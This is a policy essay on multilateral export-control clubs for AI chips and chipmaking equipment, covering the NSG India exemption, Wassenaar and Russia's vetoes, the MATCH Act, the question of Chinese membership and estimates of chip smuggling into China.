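In both earlier cases the United States was trying to hold the others to a rule, but in 2008 it wanted an exception to one. In 2005 the Bush administration had promised India civilian nuclear trade, which required an exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition of full-scope safeguards. All 45 members had to agree to it.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the demands for stricter terms at the meeting in Vienna. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon, and they wanted to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. The news report *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* says Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen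 calls in two days to win support, including one to China's foreign minister.

The members that held out against India's exemption won few concessions. The exemption refers to India's promises, including its moratorium on nuclear tests, but doesn't say that a test would end the trade. It provides only for consultations, and under the consensus rule any single member could block a decision to stop supplying India. One diplomat said that many members had felt pressured and that nobody clapped when the exemption passed.

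Commercial interests helped the American campaign. Once the most powerful member wanted to sell to India, its competitors had little reason to defend the rule. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Concerns as US-India Nuclear Deal Goes Through* (2008) reports that some governments were also under pressure from their own nuclear companies. France and Russia already had preliminary agreements with India, and Arms Control Wonk's *India Gets NSG Waiver* (2008) predicted that their reactor makers would benefit more than the American company Westinghouse.

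No member undercut another in this case, because the members changed the rule before trading. That kept the club together and avoided a public breach. But Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime. It also became harder to object when China sold more reactors to Pakistan.

### What holds a club together?

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) argues that CoCom worked best when the United States led it well, by persuading the allies that listed goods had real military value, keeping the list short enough to defend, and following the rules at home. CoCom weakened in the 1970s, when the United States itself asked for many of the exceptions. This argument fits the version of the game with a security cost of 12, where members mainly need to agree on the danger and trust one another. It also helps explain why the India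 exemption was so damaging, since the United States asked for it and the other members had expected the United States to defend the rule.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, also from 1992, Lisa Martin puts more weight on threats and promises. Often one government wants restrictions enough to impose them alone, while its partners would rather let it do so and keep trading. The leading state then has to change its partners' incentives, and its threats and promises are more convincing if it accepts costs itself and works through an institution where backing down would be embarrassing. The United States tried this openly in 1951 with a law that denied American aid to any country exporting strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The Toshiba case also supports Martin's argument, although the scale of the scandal makes it an unusual test.

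The economist William Nordhaus addressed a related problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries benefit from others' cuts in carbon emissions whether or not they make their own, so voluntary agreements tend to stay weak. Nordhaus proposed that club members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, which would make staying outside expensive without requiring anyone to judge each country's conduct. In his simulations, even a modest tariff could bring many countries in when the club's carbon price was low.

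A chip club could use access to its chips and equipment in the same way. But Nordhaus's tariff is aimed at outsiders, and a chip club would have to punish its own members for undercutting, who are hard to replace. If the United States punished TSMC or SK hynix by cutting off trade, Nvidia could not make its chips. American companies' dependence on Toshiba limited the sanctions in 1988, and they depend much more on TSMC and SK hynix.

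### Should the United States compensate its allies?

Instead of punishing allies, the United States could compensate them. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven economic costs that its AI controls impose on allied economies. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 at Washington's request, although some Japanese policymakers and executives feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of customers their companies relied on. Disputes over Dutch and Japanese equipment have continued since.

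In the game, a member may make a sale that harms another member more than itself. Suppose an ally could earn 10 from a sale and expects a loss to its own security of only 2, while the United States would lose 12. The ally gains 8 by selling, so it would need a payment of at least 8 to give up the sale. The United States should be willing to pay that to avoid losing 12. Any payment between 8 and 12 leaves both governments better off, even though they disagree about the danger.

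Washington can't observe how much security the ally thinks it is losing. An ally that privately puts the loss at 7 would accept a payment of 3, but it has an incentive to say 2 and ask for 8. Payments could also encourage governments to threaten sales they would never have made. Lost revenue is hard to measure too, because some Chinese customers would have switched to domestic suppliers anyway. And American companies that have lost sales to the same controls would ask why the government was using their taxes to compensate foreign competitors.

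Some argue that allies will recover lost export revenue without payments. ITIF's *South Korea should choose friends over foes for semiconductor production* (2025) predicts that stricter South Korean controls will earn the country better access to allied markets, gradually offsetting lower exports to China. But a company loses its Chinese orders at once, while the new business depends on decisions by other governments and customers. Others doubt what the payments would achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

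Compensation also does little to reassure an ally that doubts American intentions. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) finds it unclear whether the controls are meant for national security, revenue or industrial policy, and reports that European leaders fear any part of them could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing. The American decision to consider H200 sales to China makes that fear reasonable. An ally that gives up a Chinese customer may find a year later that Washington has allowed an American company to supply that customer. A payment covers the lost sales but not the loss of the customer to an American competitor, so Washington would probably gain more by committing not to sell what it asks its allies to refuse.

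## Do the chip-producing states act as a club today?

The chip-producing states have coordinated some of their export controls since 2022, but they have never agreed on rules for a club. The United States has usually adopted a control first and then asked the others to follow.

### The allied controls since 2022

The American controls of October 2022 kept US companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and from servicing machines in its most advanced plants. Dutch and Japanese companies could still do both. In January 2023, the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment on its control list that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. A year later, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older models that the United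 States had been controlling because they contained American parts.

Measures like these are plurilateral controls, which several like-minded states adopt in parallel outside the established regimes. The allies used them because Russia could veto new entries on Wassenaar's list. They could legally do so because the old regimes coordinate national laws but don't replace them. Japan's foreign trade law, for example, lets the government add equipment to its control list by ordinance. Japan's 2023 rules name no target country and apply to exports everywhere, with easier terms for about 40 friendly countries and territories.

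In the European Union, the common control list binds every member, but the dual-use regulation also lets a government control unlisted goods for public security reasons. The Netherlands used this power in 2023, and other members can choose to apply the Dutch list to their own exporters. In September 2025, the European Commission reduced the need for such national lists by adding advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to the common list, although Wassenaar members had not agreed to control them. The Commission updated the list again in September 2026.

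Washington has rewarded states that follow its lead. In September 2024, BIS created a licence exception that lets exporters send certain items, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, to countries with equivalent controls on those items without applying for a licence. BIS decides which countries qualify, so the arrangement works somewhat like a club whose members the United States chooses. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan, although no one can make advanced AI chips in large numbers without their factories.

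The allied controls still differ on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies maintain machines in advanced Chinese plants, even machines the companies could no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at these plants to calibrate tools and replace parts. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot legally do the same work.

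### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in Washington in December 2025, is the group that looks most like a chip club. Its declaration is not legally binding and covers the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The signatories say they will work together on secure supply chains, encourage investment in one another's industries, reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

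Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the early signatories. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India joined in February, and others signed in June. The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but did not sign there, while Taiwan and the European Union took part as guests. The group therefore began without the signatures of the governments with authority over ASML and TSMC.

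Pax Silica does not coordinate refusals to export. Its declaration contains no control list and does not require members to report denials or consult each other before approving a sale. Its membership would also be odd for a supplier club, because the Gulf states buy AI chips but don't make them. They bring capital and energy, which suits a group meant to build up supply. Members accept no duty to regulate AI developers when they join, so Pax Silica is quite different from O'Keefe's Chips for Peace.

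European governments are divided over whether the EU should join, perhaps partly because they agree with Washington about dependence on China but not about China's AI industry. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026) describes the EU as turning sharply against Chinese overcapacity and control of supply chains, and as developing new trade instruments against Beijing. But Reiners calls this policy defensive and argues that Europe even benefits from Chinese competition with American companies' closed models. A European government could therefore support joint investment in mineral refining and still not want to join a group it saw as an American campaign against Chinese AI.

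### Washington changes its own line

The United States changed its policy on selling chips several times while it was asking allies to restrict equipment. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits on sales to China, and sales stopped. In July, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

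President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. By the measure in the US rules, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review put this decision into effect, and the 25% became a tariff that Nvidia pays when the chips enter the United States for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is easier to defend in court.

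A share of the revenue gives the licensing government a financial reason to approve sales. If Chinese companies want to buy $10 billion worth of H200s, refusing the licences costs the US Treasury $2.5 billion. Normally the exporter bears most of the loss from export controls, and the government's direct loss is much smaller. The arrangement also makes it harder for the United States to tell an ally that a similar sale would be too dangerous at any price.

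American policy has since become stricter in some respects. BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, and Congress is considering a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. But the administration was still licensing H200s case by case in early December, according to Faisal. Congress had pressed for a harder line throughout the autumn. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressuring Trump during his September meeting with Xi.

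CERRE reports a fear among European leaders that Washington might trade away its controls, and these reversals support it. Reiners similarly argues that Trump might leave a strict law on equipment partly unenforced, since he has tried to protect Nvidia and keep good relations with Xi. Even then, ASML would risk enforcement if Trump changed his mind or a more hawkish president succeeded him.

### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

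The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to copy American equipment controls. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. A House committee then replaced the text with a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

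**Equipment.** The original bill covers chipmaking equipment and components that China and other "countries of concern" don't produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would apply this test as of the day the bill becomes law, so a tool would stay covered even if Chinese companies later learned to make it. The bill also names some items that must be covered whatever their performance, including all immersion lithography machines. The committee's version omits the date and replaces the named items with references to entries on the US control list. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools but left the core of the bill intact.

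An opening statement in the original names 15 Chinese companies that Congress thinks the government should cut off completely. They include Huawei, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and ten makers of chipmaking equipment, such as SMEE. That statement has no legal force, but a later definition does. The definition covers any plant in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, any facility that has ever belonged to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, and companies that have joint research agreements with them. For these facilities, the ban covers almost any item containing American technology, not only the listed equipment.

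The committee's version drops the 15 names and no longer singles out Huawei or Hua Hong, although their advanced plants would still be covered. Both versions exempt foreign companies' existing plants in China. The exemption matters most to South Korea, since Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their memory chips there.

The bill would require American officials to begin talks with the other equipment-producing countries at once. After 150 days, they would either certify to Congress that all those countries had adopted equivalent controls or list the ones that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a country was taking concrete steps to comply. The committee's version allows 240 days and an extension of up to 60 days. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the first deadline would be 19 May 2027 in the original version and 17 August 2027 in the committee's.

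Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States would then claim jurisdiction over the equipment itself for every country on the list. The original bill covers a foreign machine if it contains any controlled US content, or even a chip presumably made with American tools. In practice, that includes every modern lithography machine. Washington could also act indirectly by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with the American components they buy.

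If the Netherlands still allows ASML to maintain a machine at SMIC in June 2027, the original bill would require an ASML engineer to get an American licence before repairing it or advising SMIC by video link, and officials would have to refuse. The committee's version requires a licence for servicing but does not order officials outright to refuse it. According to ChinaTalk, if ASML serviced the machine without a licence, the United States could in theory fine the company, seize assets or cut it off from American technology.

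Once a country adopted equivalent controls, American officials could lift their restrictions on its exports. If they later decided that it had weakened those controls, they would have to restore the restrictions within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

| | Bill as introduced | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
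| Licences for listed equipment | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in covered plants | Licence required, and denied | Licence required |
| Companies singled out by name | 15 in the opening statement | None |
| Protection for US toolmakers | Aim of a "level global playing field" | Officials may not grant extensions that harm US technology leadership |

A companion bill in the Senate puts more weight on positive incentives for allies. ChinaTalk regards this as mainly a difference in tone.

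### The case for the bill

Supporters want to control the part of the chain that China is furthest from replacing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls immersion lithography the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain, because a few companies make the machines and their engineers have to maintain them. It argues that ending that maintenance could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicts in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China won't be able to make its own chips "for years to come". Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, have also asked House leaders to include stronger chip controls in the defence bill.

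Another argument is that the present rules are unfair to American companies, which lost the servicing business in 2022 while their foreign competitors kept it. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That seems too high for ASML, since all its Chinese business is about a fifth of its revenue. But the complaint doesn't depend on the exact share, because American toolmakers gave up sales on the assumption that the allies would follow, and the allies haven't done so on servicing.

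ChinaTalk also sees an advantage in Congress making the decision. A president can't easily offer Beijing something that a law forbids, so the bill would take chipmaking equipment out of the bargaining between Trump and Xi. That would give allies some assurance that Washington won't sell China the equipment it asks them not to sell, although the bill would leave the H200 policy unchanged.

The servicing ban's effect is uncertain. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would be unusable within a year, but doubts this. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese, and Chinese plants could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to get. Lithography machines regularly need new laser components, and it is unclear whether the bill would still let outside suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton deliver them. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might also be able to supply some.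 China already has etching and deposition tools close to what it needs, so the ban would probably hurt most in lithography.

### The Dutch case against it

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach into other countries. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. He added that the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it became law. This is a change of tone for a government that criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since.

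Under the U.S. bill, ASML would lose new sales in China and could have to break contracts to service machines it has already sold. Other European companies would suffer too, including Zeiss and Trumpf, the German suppliers of ASML's optics and lasers. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's own controls worked and let nothing through. These details come from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in reporting quarrels between the allies but was relaying a Politico report.

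China might also retaliate. Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing machines in China, to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The Netherlands would then bear much of the retaliation for a policy the United States chose.

The Dutch position is strongest on who should decide and weaker on whether the present controls are enough. Šefčovič's assurance that nothing leaks doesn't address servicing that Dutch law allows, which can keep an advanced Chinese chip plant running.

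A 1982 dispute suggests how a confrontation might go. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the business of particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. Washington would also have to consider that cutting ASML off from American components would soon hurt American companies, since TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips.

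### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

The House committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, but its prospects looked poor for much of the year. In July, Senator Jim Banks (2026) described significant opposition from the technology industry to all three chip bills then attached to the Senate's defence package. Reiners attributes the bill's revival to revelations in November about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore, which also weakened Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's influence in Washington.

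By 5 December, the MATCH Act was one of the three chip bills due to go into the annual defence authorization bill. The final text was expected within days and Congress had not yet voted on it, so it was still unclear which deadline would apply. A version filed with the U.S. House Rules Committee used the committee's milder wording, but Stan's report in late November still put the allies' deadline at 150 days.

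### The working parts of a club

The table shows which working parts of the older supplier clubs the chip-producing states have.

| Working part | Does it exist? | What the MATCH Act would change |
|---|---|---|
| Common list | Partly: national lists overlap, but the states have no agreed text | Allies would have to match an American list of equipment |
| Denial notifications | Only among EU members, as far as published rules show | Nothing |
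| No-undercut rule | Only among EU members, as a duty to consult | Washington would block sales and servicing that an ally still allowed |
| Consultation | Yes, but without a fixed procedure | Talks would have a deadline and a penalty |
| Shared purpose | Only in part | Nothing |

The EU entries come from its dual-use regulation, which requires a member to check, before approving an export, whether another member has recently refused an essentially identical one, and to consult that member if so. But most potential rivals in the chip supply chain are on different continents. If the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a deposition tool to a Chinese plant, it must tell Germany, but no published rule requires it to tell Japan, where the plant is more likely to find a substitute. The governments may exchange such information privately.

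The purpose is harder to assess because each government describes its own differently. The three equipment-producing governments all say they want to keep advanced chips from strengthening China's military. The United States has also tried to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, while taking a share of the revenue from H200 sales. European governments don't share that broader aim and get none of the revenue. If the allies disagree about why to refuse sales, they will probably disagree about which sales to refuse, particularly when a machine makes chips for both cars and data centres.

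For now, American jurisdiction takes the place of most of the missing rules. The foreign direct product rule can stop an ally's company from undercutting the United States, but the allies have nothing similar to stop an American sale. When Washington approved the H200 for China, the Netherlands and Japan had no right to be consulted, even though both had given up equipment sales to keep China from making such chips.

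## What happens when a rival power is a member?

The United States and its allies coordinate their chip controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is a member and can veto additions to the list. Western governments admitted Russia in the 1990s knowing it would have a veto, because they expected it to do more damage as an arms seller outside the arrangement.

### The bargain that brought Russia in

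After the Cold War, CoCom's members wanted Russia to convert arms factories to civilian work and build a market economy, and a technology embargo made both harder. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* mentions a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets. But Russia was selling arms to Iran. Lynn Davis, a US under secretary of state, said these sales had to stop before Russia could join, although it was "everybody's goal to have Russia in the regime", according to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*.

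In June 1995, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, settled the matter in a confidential memo. Russia would sign no new arms deals with Iran and would complete existing orders by the end of 1999. In exchange, the United States would support Russia as a founding member. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia did not strictly keep its promise, and that in November 2000 the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, withdrew the promise and blamed American publicity about the memo. Russia's membership was permanent, so it kept its seat after withdrawing the promise that had won it American support.

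Russia was a difficult member of the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start. The Jamestown Foundation, citing an unnamed diplomat, reported in April 1996 that Moscow was holding up the first plenary by refusing to tell other members about its arms sales to states the West regarded as pariahs. Cooperation later improved. The Russian Foreign Ministry praised the results of the 2004 plenary, where members admitted Slovenia, changed the control lists and discussed controls on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

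### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, so outsiders learn of Russia's vetoes mainly from other governments. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's review of 2023. The Dutch trade minister expected Russia to block a proposal on advanced chipmaking equipment as well.

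WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) gives a longer list from the EU's September 2025 update, including advanced computing chips, chipmaking and testing equipment, and industrial 3D printers. The list also includes laboratory equipment of the kind the Australia Group deals with. Russia isn't a member of that group, so a Russian veto can't explain every item.

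Some of the proposals would have moved slowly anyway. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, which covers the previous year, Brockmann expected talks on quantum technology and 3D printing to need more time whatever happened in Ukraine. But Russia has a practical reason to object. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments used the clubs' lists to help decide what to stop selling to Russia, so any item that Russia lets onto a list may become another thing it can't buy.

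Russia has also kept out new members. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago and says it meets all the formal conditions. In a government document, it blames Russia for the delay, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). A member has also blocked Albania, but the European Commission hasn't said which one. Both countries belong to NATO.

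Russia blocked agreement on public statements and on who should be chair in the other two clubs it belongs to, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It would accept so few countries as chair that Brazil chaired both for much of the same period in 2023 and 2024. Wassenaar could still report on its plenaries, because its chair issues a statement that doesn't need consensus.

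Wassenaar's members still agree on a good deal. In 2022 they considered 105 proposals. They created new entries for certain submarine motors and for supersonic flight technology that year, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 they added equipment for making certain electronic components. Even the blocked proposals were useful, because governments discussed controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing at Wassenaar and then, SIPRI notes, adopted them in national and EU law.

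Russia has weakened the arrangement, and so has the United States, whose Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

### Wassenaar minus one

The other members can't expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for it, and removing a member would need Russia's own vote. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* adds that Russia won't leave voluntarily, since its seat gives it status and protects its interests. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had a written rule allowing expulsion by a two-thirds vote, and its members ended Russia's membership within three weeks of the invasion.

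In January 2024, American and European officials discussed continuing without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". The other members could either found a new regime or stay in Wassenaar and adopt the blocked controls in parallel.

Supporters of a common list argue that without one, each government writes its own and exporters use the gaps. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) describes how a Spanish company that can't export a product from Spain could sell it to a customer in another EU country, who could legally export it from there. VDMA, the German engineering association, wanted members to apply the controls under discussion whether or not Russia vetoed them. In May 2024, EU ministers supported work on a legal way to do this, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

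The EU found a way to add controls without a new law. The Commission can update the common list itself, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the clubs or by treaty. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted extra commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement hadn't adopted them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) then made the controls binding in all 27 countries.

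A new regime would be riskier. Many countries refer to Wassenaar's list in their laws, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar controls without being members. India and Turkey might refuse to join, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" framework. European governments worry that a club without Russia would openly target China. Proposed replacements have failed to win support, which SIPRI takes as evidence that the old clubs still do something the alternatives can't.

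Staying in Wassenaar while adopting extra controls outside it avoids most of these problems, and the allies have done roughly this. The main drawback is that fewer countries take part. In late 2024, CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced controls similar to the new American ones, whereas Wassenaar has 42 members.

### China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. Earlier that month, China had signed a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. Pakistan doesn't accept full-scope safeguards, but the group's guidelines exempt agreements that a country made before it joined, so the sale could go ahead.

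In 2010 it emerged that Chinese companies would build two more reactors at Chashma. China said that an agreement with Pakistan from before 2004 covered these as well. American officials objected that China hadn't mentioned the two reactors when it told the group about its existing commitments. China has never published the agreement, and the group couldn't rule against China without China's consent. China has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma.

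Membership may still have had some effect. IAEA inspectors have access to all these reactors, and nobody has shown that China repeated its weapons assistance of the 1980s. But China began to change its behaviour more than a decade before it joined, so membership can't explain most of the change.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied days later. China said the members should first agree on a rule for all countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have helped Pakistan too. Several other members also had doubts about India, but China's resistance was the main obstacle. Brockmann and Héau report that India was still lobbying for admission in 2023, with American support. By then India had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, the three clubs that don't include China.

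India can buy reactors without joining the group because of a 2008 exemption, which China allowed to pass. Membership would give India something more valuable, a veto over every later decision, which it could use to block Pakistan's application or easier terms for Pakistan. This may be why China was willing to accept the exemption but not India's membership.

### China outside the other clubs

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. SIPRI attributes this to the members' concerns about Chinese exports and says China then lost interest.

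Accounts differ on whether China ever applied to join Wassenaar. SIPRI describes a pending application, while a diplomat in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied". According to the newspaper's 2026 article, which The Star republished as *Wassenaar Arrangement*, China held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008.

China now makes many of the goods on Wassenaar's list or close substitutes for them. When members decide whether to control an item, they consider whether buyers can get it elsewhere, so Chinese production can make listing it pointless. SIPRI suggested in June 2026 that the clubs review China's applications, hoping that closer ties would encourage Beijing to drop controls that go beyond the agreed lists. But the United States and Japan might well object, and China would bring a second powerful veto to an arrangement that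 already struggles with Russia's.

The members also get some of the benefit of Chinese membership without admitting China. China has based some of its own controls, including those on drones, on Wassenaar's list, while accusing "certain countries" of trying to turn the clubs into a new CoCom.

### Would China strengthen a compute club?

The main reason to admit a rival is to stop it from supplying buyers that the club refuses. In the earlier example, chips were worth $10 billion a year to a buyer whose best alternative was worth $7 billion, so the club could impose conditions costing up to $3 billion. Suppose the alternative is Chinese and the buyer's next choice is worth only $2 billion. If China joined and applied the same conditions, the limit would rise to $8 billion.

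The gain from China's membership depends on China treating friendly buyers like all others, which it did not do with Pakistan. If China claimed that an old contract covered a friendly buyer's chips, that buyer would still have its $7 billion alternative. China could also veto any attempt to close the loophole.

For now, Huawei can sell nearly all its AI chips at home, so China has few to export and the club would gain little by recruiting it as a supplier. If Huawei solves its memory and manufacturing problems, China will have more chips to export and the club will gain more by recruiting it, but China will also need the club's chips less and can demand more for joining. The best time to negotiate is probably when Chinese exports are close enough to worry the club's members but China still wants foreign chips and machines, though governments may not recognise that moment when it comes.

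Membership would also give China information. A denial notification can reveal which front companies other governments have identified. A rival that sees a proposed addition to the control list can buy the item before the rule takes effect. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the American controls took effect, and they would have had much longer to do so if the allies had needed three years to negotiate those controls in a group that included China. The other members would learn about Chinese refusals and customers in return, but only what China chose to report.

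Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on the club's purpose. The allies' current controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China's military, and a club with that purpose can't sensibly give China a vote. But a club meant to make every frontier developer test its models would be badly incomplete without China, which has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power.

O'Keefe does not rule out Chinese membership, because the dangers of AI may cross political systems and countries made agreements with their adversaries during the Cold War. Belfield's forecast of an agency of American allies fits current policy better, but O'Keefe's argument will become stronger if Chinese chips improve. The founders could start without China and publish terms under which it could join later.

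### Limiting a rival's power

A compute club could set its control list by majority vote. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China were members and a decision needed four votes, China alone couldn't block it. China would have to accept Taiwan as a fellow member, as it does in the World Trade Organization.

A consensus rule can prevent action even when most states want it. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November 2026 a conference on conventional weapons failed to open treaty negotiations on AI weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

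But a majority could also outvote the Netherlands on a rule that mainly affects ASML, and the Dutch already object to Washington deciding such things for them. An outvoted government might not put the decision into law. The club could instead let any group of members adopt a control among themselves. Nobody could then block it, but any member that stayed out could sell the item without breaking a rule.

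Staged entry would let a rival accept obligations before it received a vote or confidential information. The Missile Technology Control Regime does something similar with "adherents", which promise to follow its rules and in return receive briefings and invitations to some meetings. Only four countries had signed up by the end of 2023, perhaps because the benefits are small. A chip club could offer more, such as easier licences for declared civilian data centres. It should also require a candidate to publish every existing supply contract, with quantities and end dates, so that the candidate cannot later claim that an old agreement covers new sales.

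A suspension clause needs a voting rule that prevents the offender from blocking its own suspension. In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe let its members act without the consent of a state that had seriously violated its commitments, and suspended Yugoslavia that year. But one friendly government can still protect an offender under such a rule, because all the other members must agree. The Council of Europe's two-thirds rule is safer. Suspension could remove a chip supplier's vote and its access to denial notifications, but the supplier might respond by selling to all the buyers the club had refused.

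The allies could also keep their club and make a separate agreement with China. Each side would have its own control list, and both would promise to refuse chips to terrorist groups and to projects that failed agreed safety tests. They would exchange denial notifications only for those buyers. China would get no veto over allied controls, and if the agreement collapsed, the allied club would still exist.

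From 1975, the United States similarly worked with the Soviet Union in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while using CoCom to deny technology to the Soviet bloc. They could cooperate because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China may both want to keep advanced AI from terrorists, but they compete to supply AI to many of the same countries, so they would find it harder to agree on which other buyers to refuse.

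## Do chip controls still work when computing can be rented and models copied?

Even if every member of a chip club refused to sell AI chips to China, Chinese companies could buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries, download a finished model, or train their own model on another model's answers. Smuggling and renting together have probably given China more AI compute than its own chipmakers have.

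### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the country's compute and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells, and gives 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The first method also assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate Epoch AI based partly on research on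 tax evasion.

Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. They allege in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but give a specific figure for only $510 million worth. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

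Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

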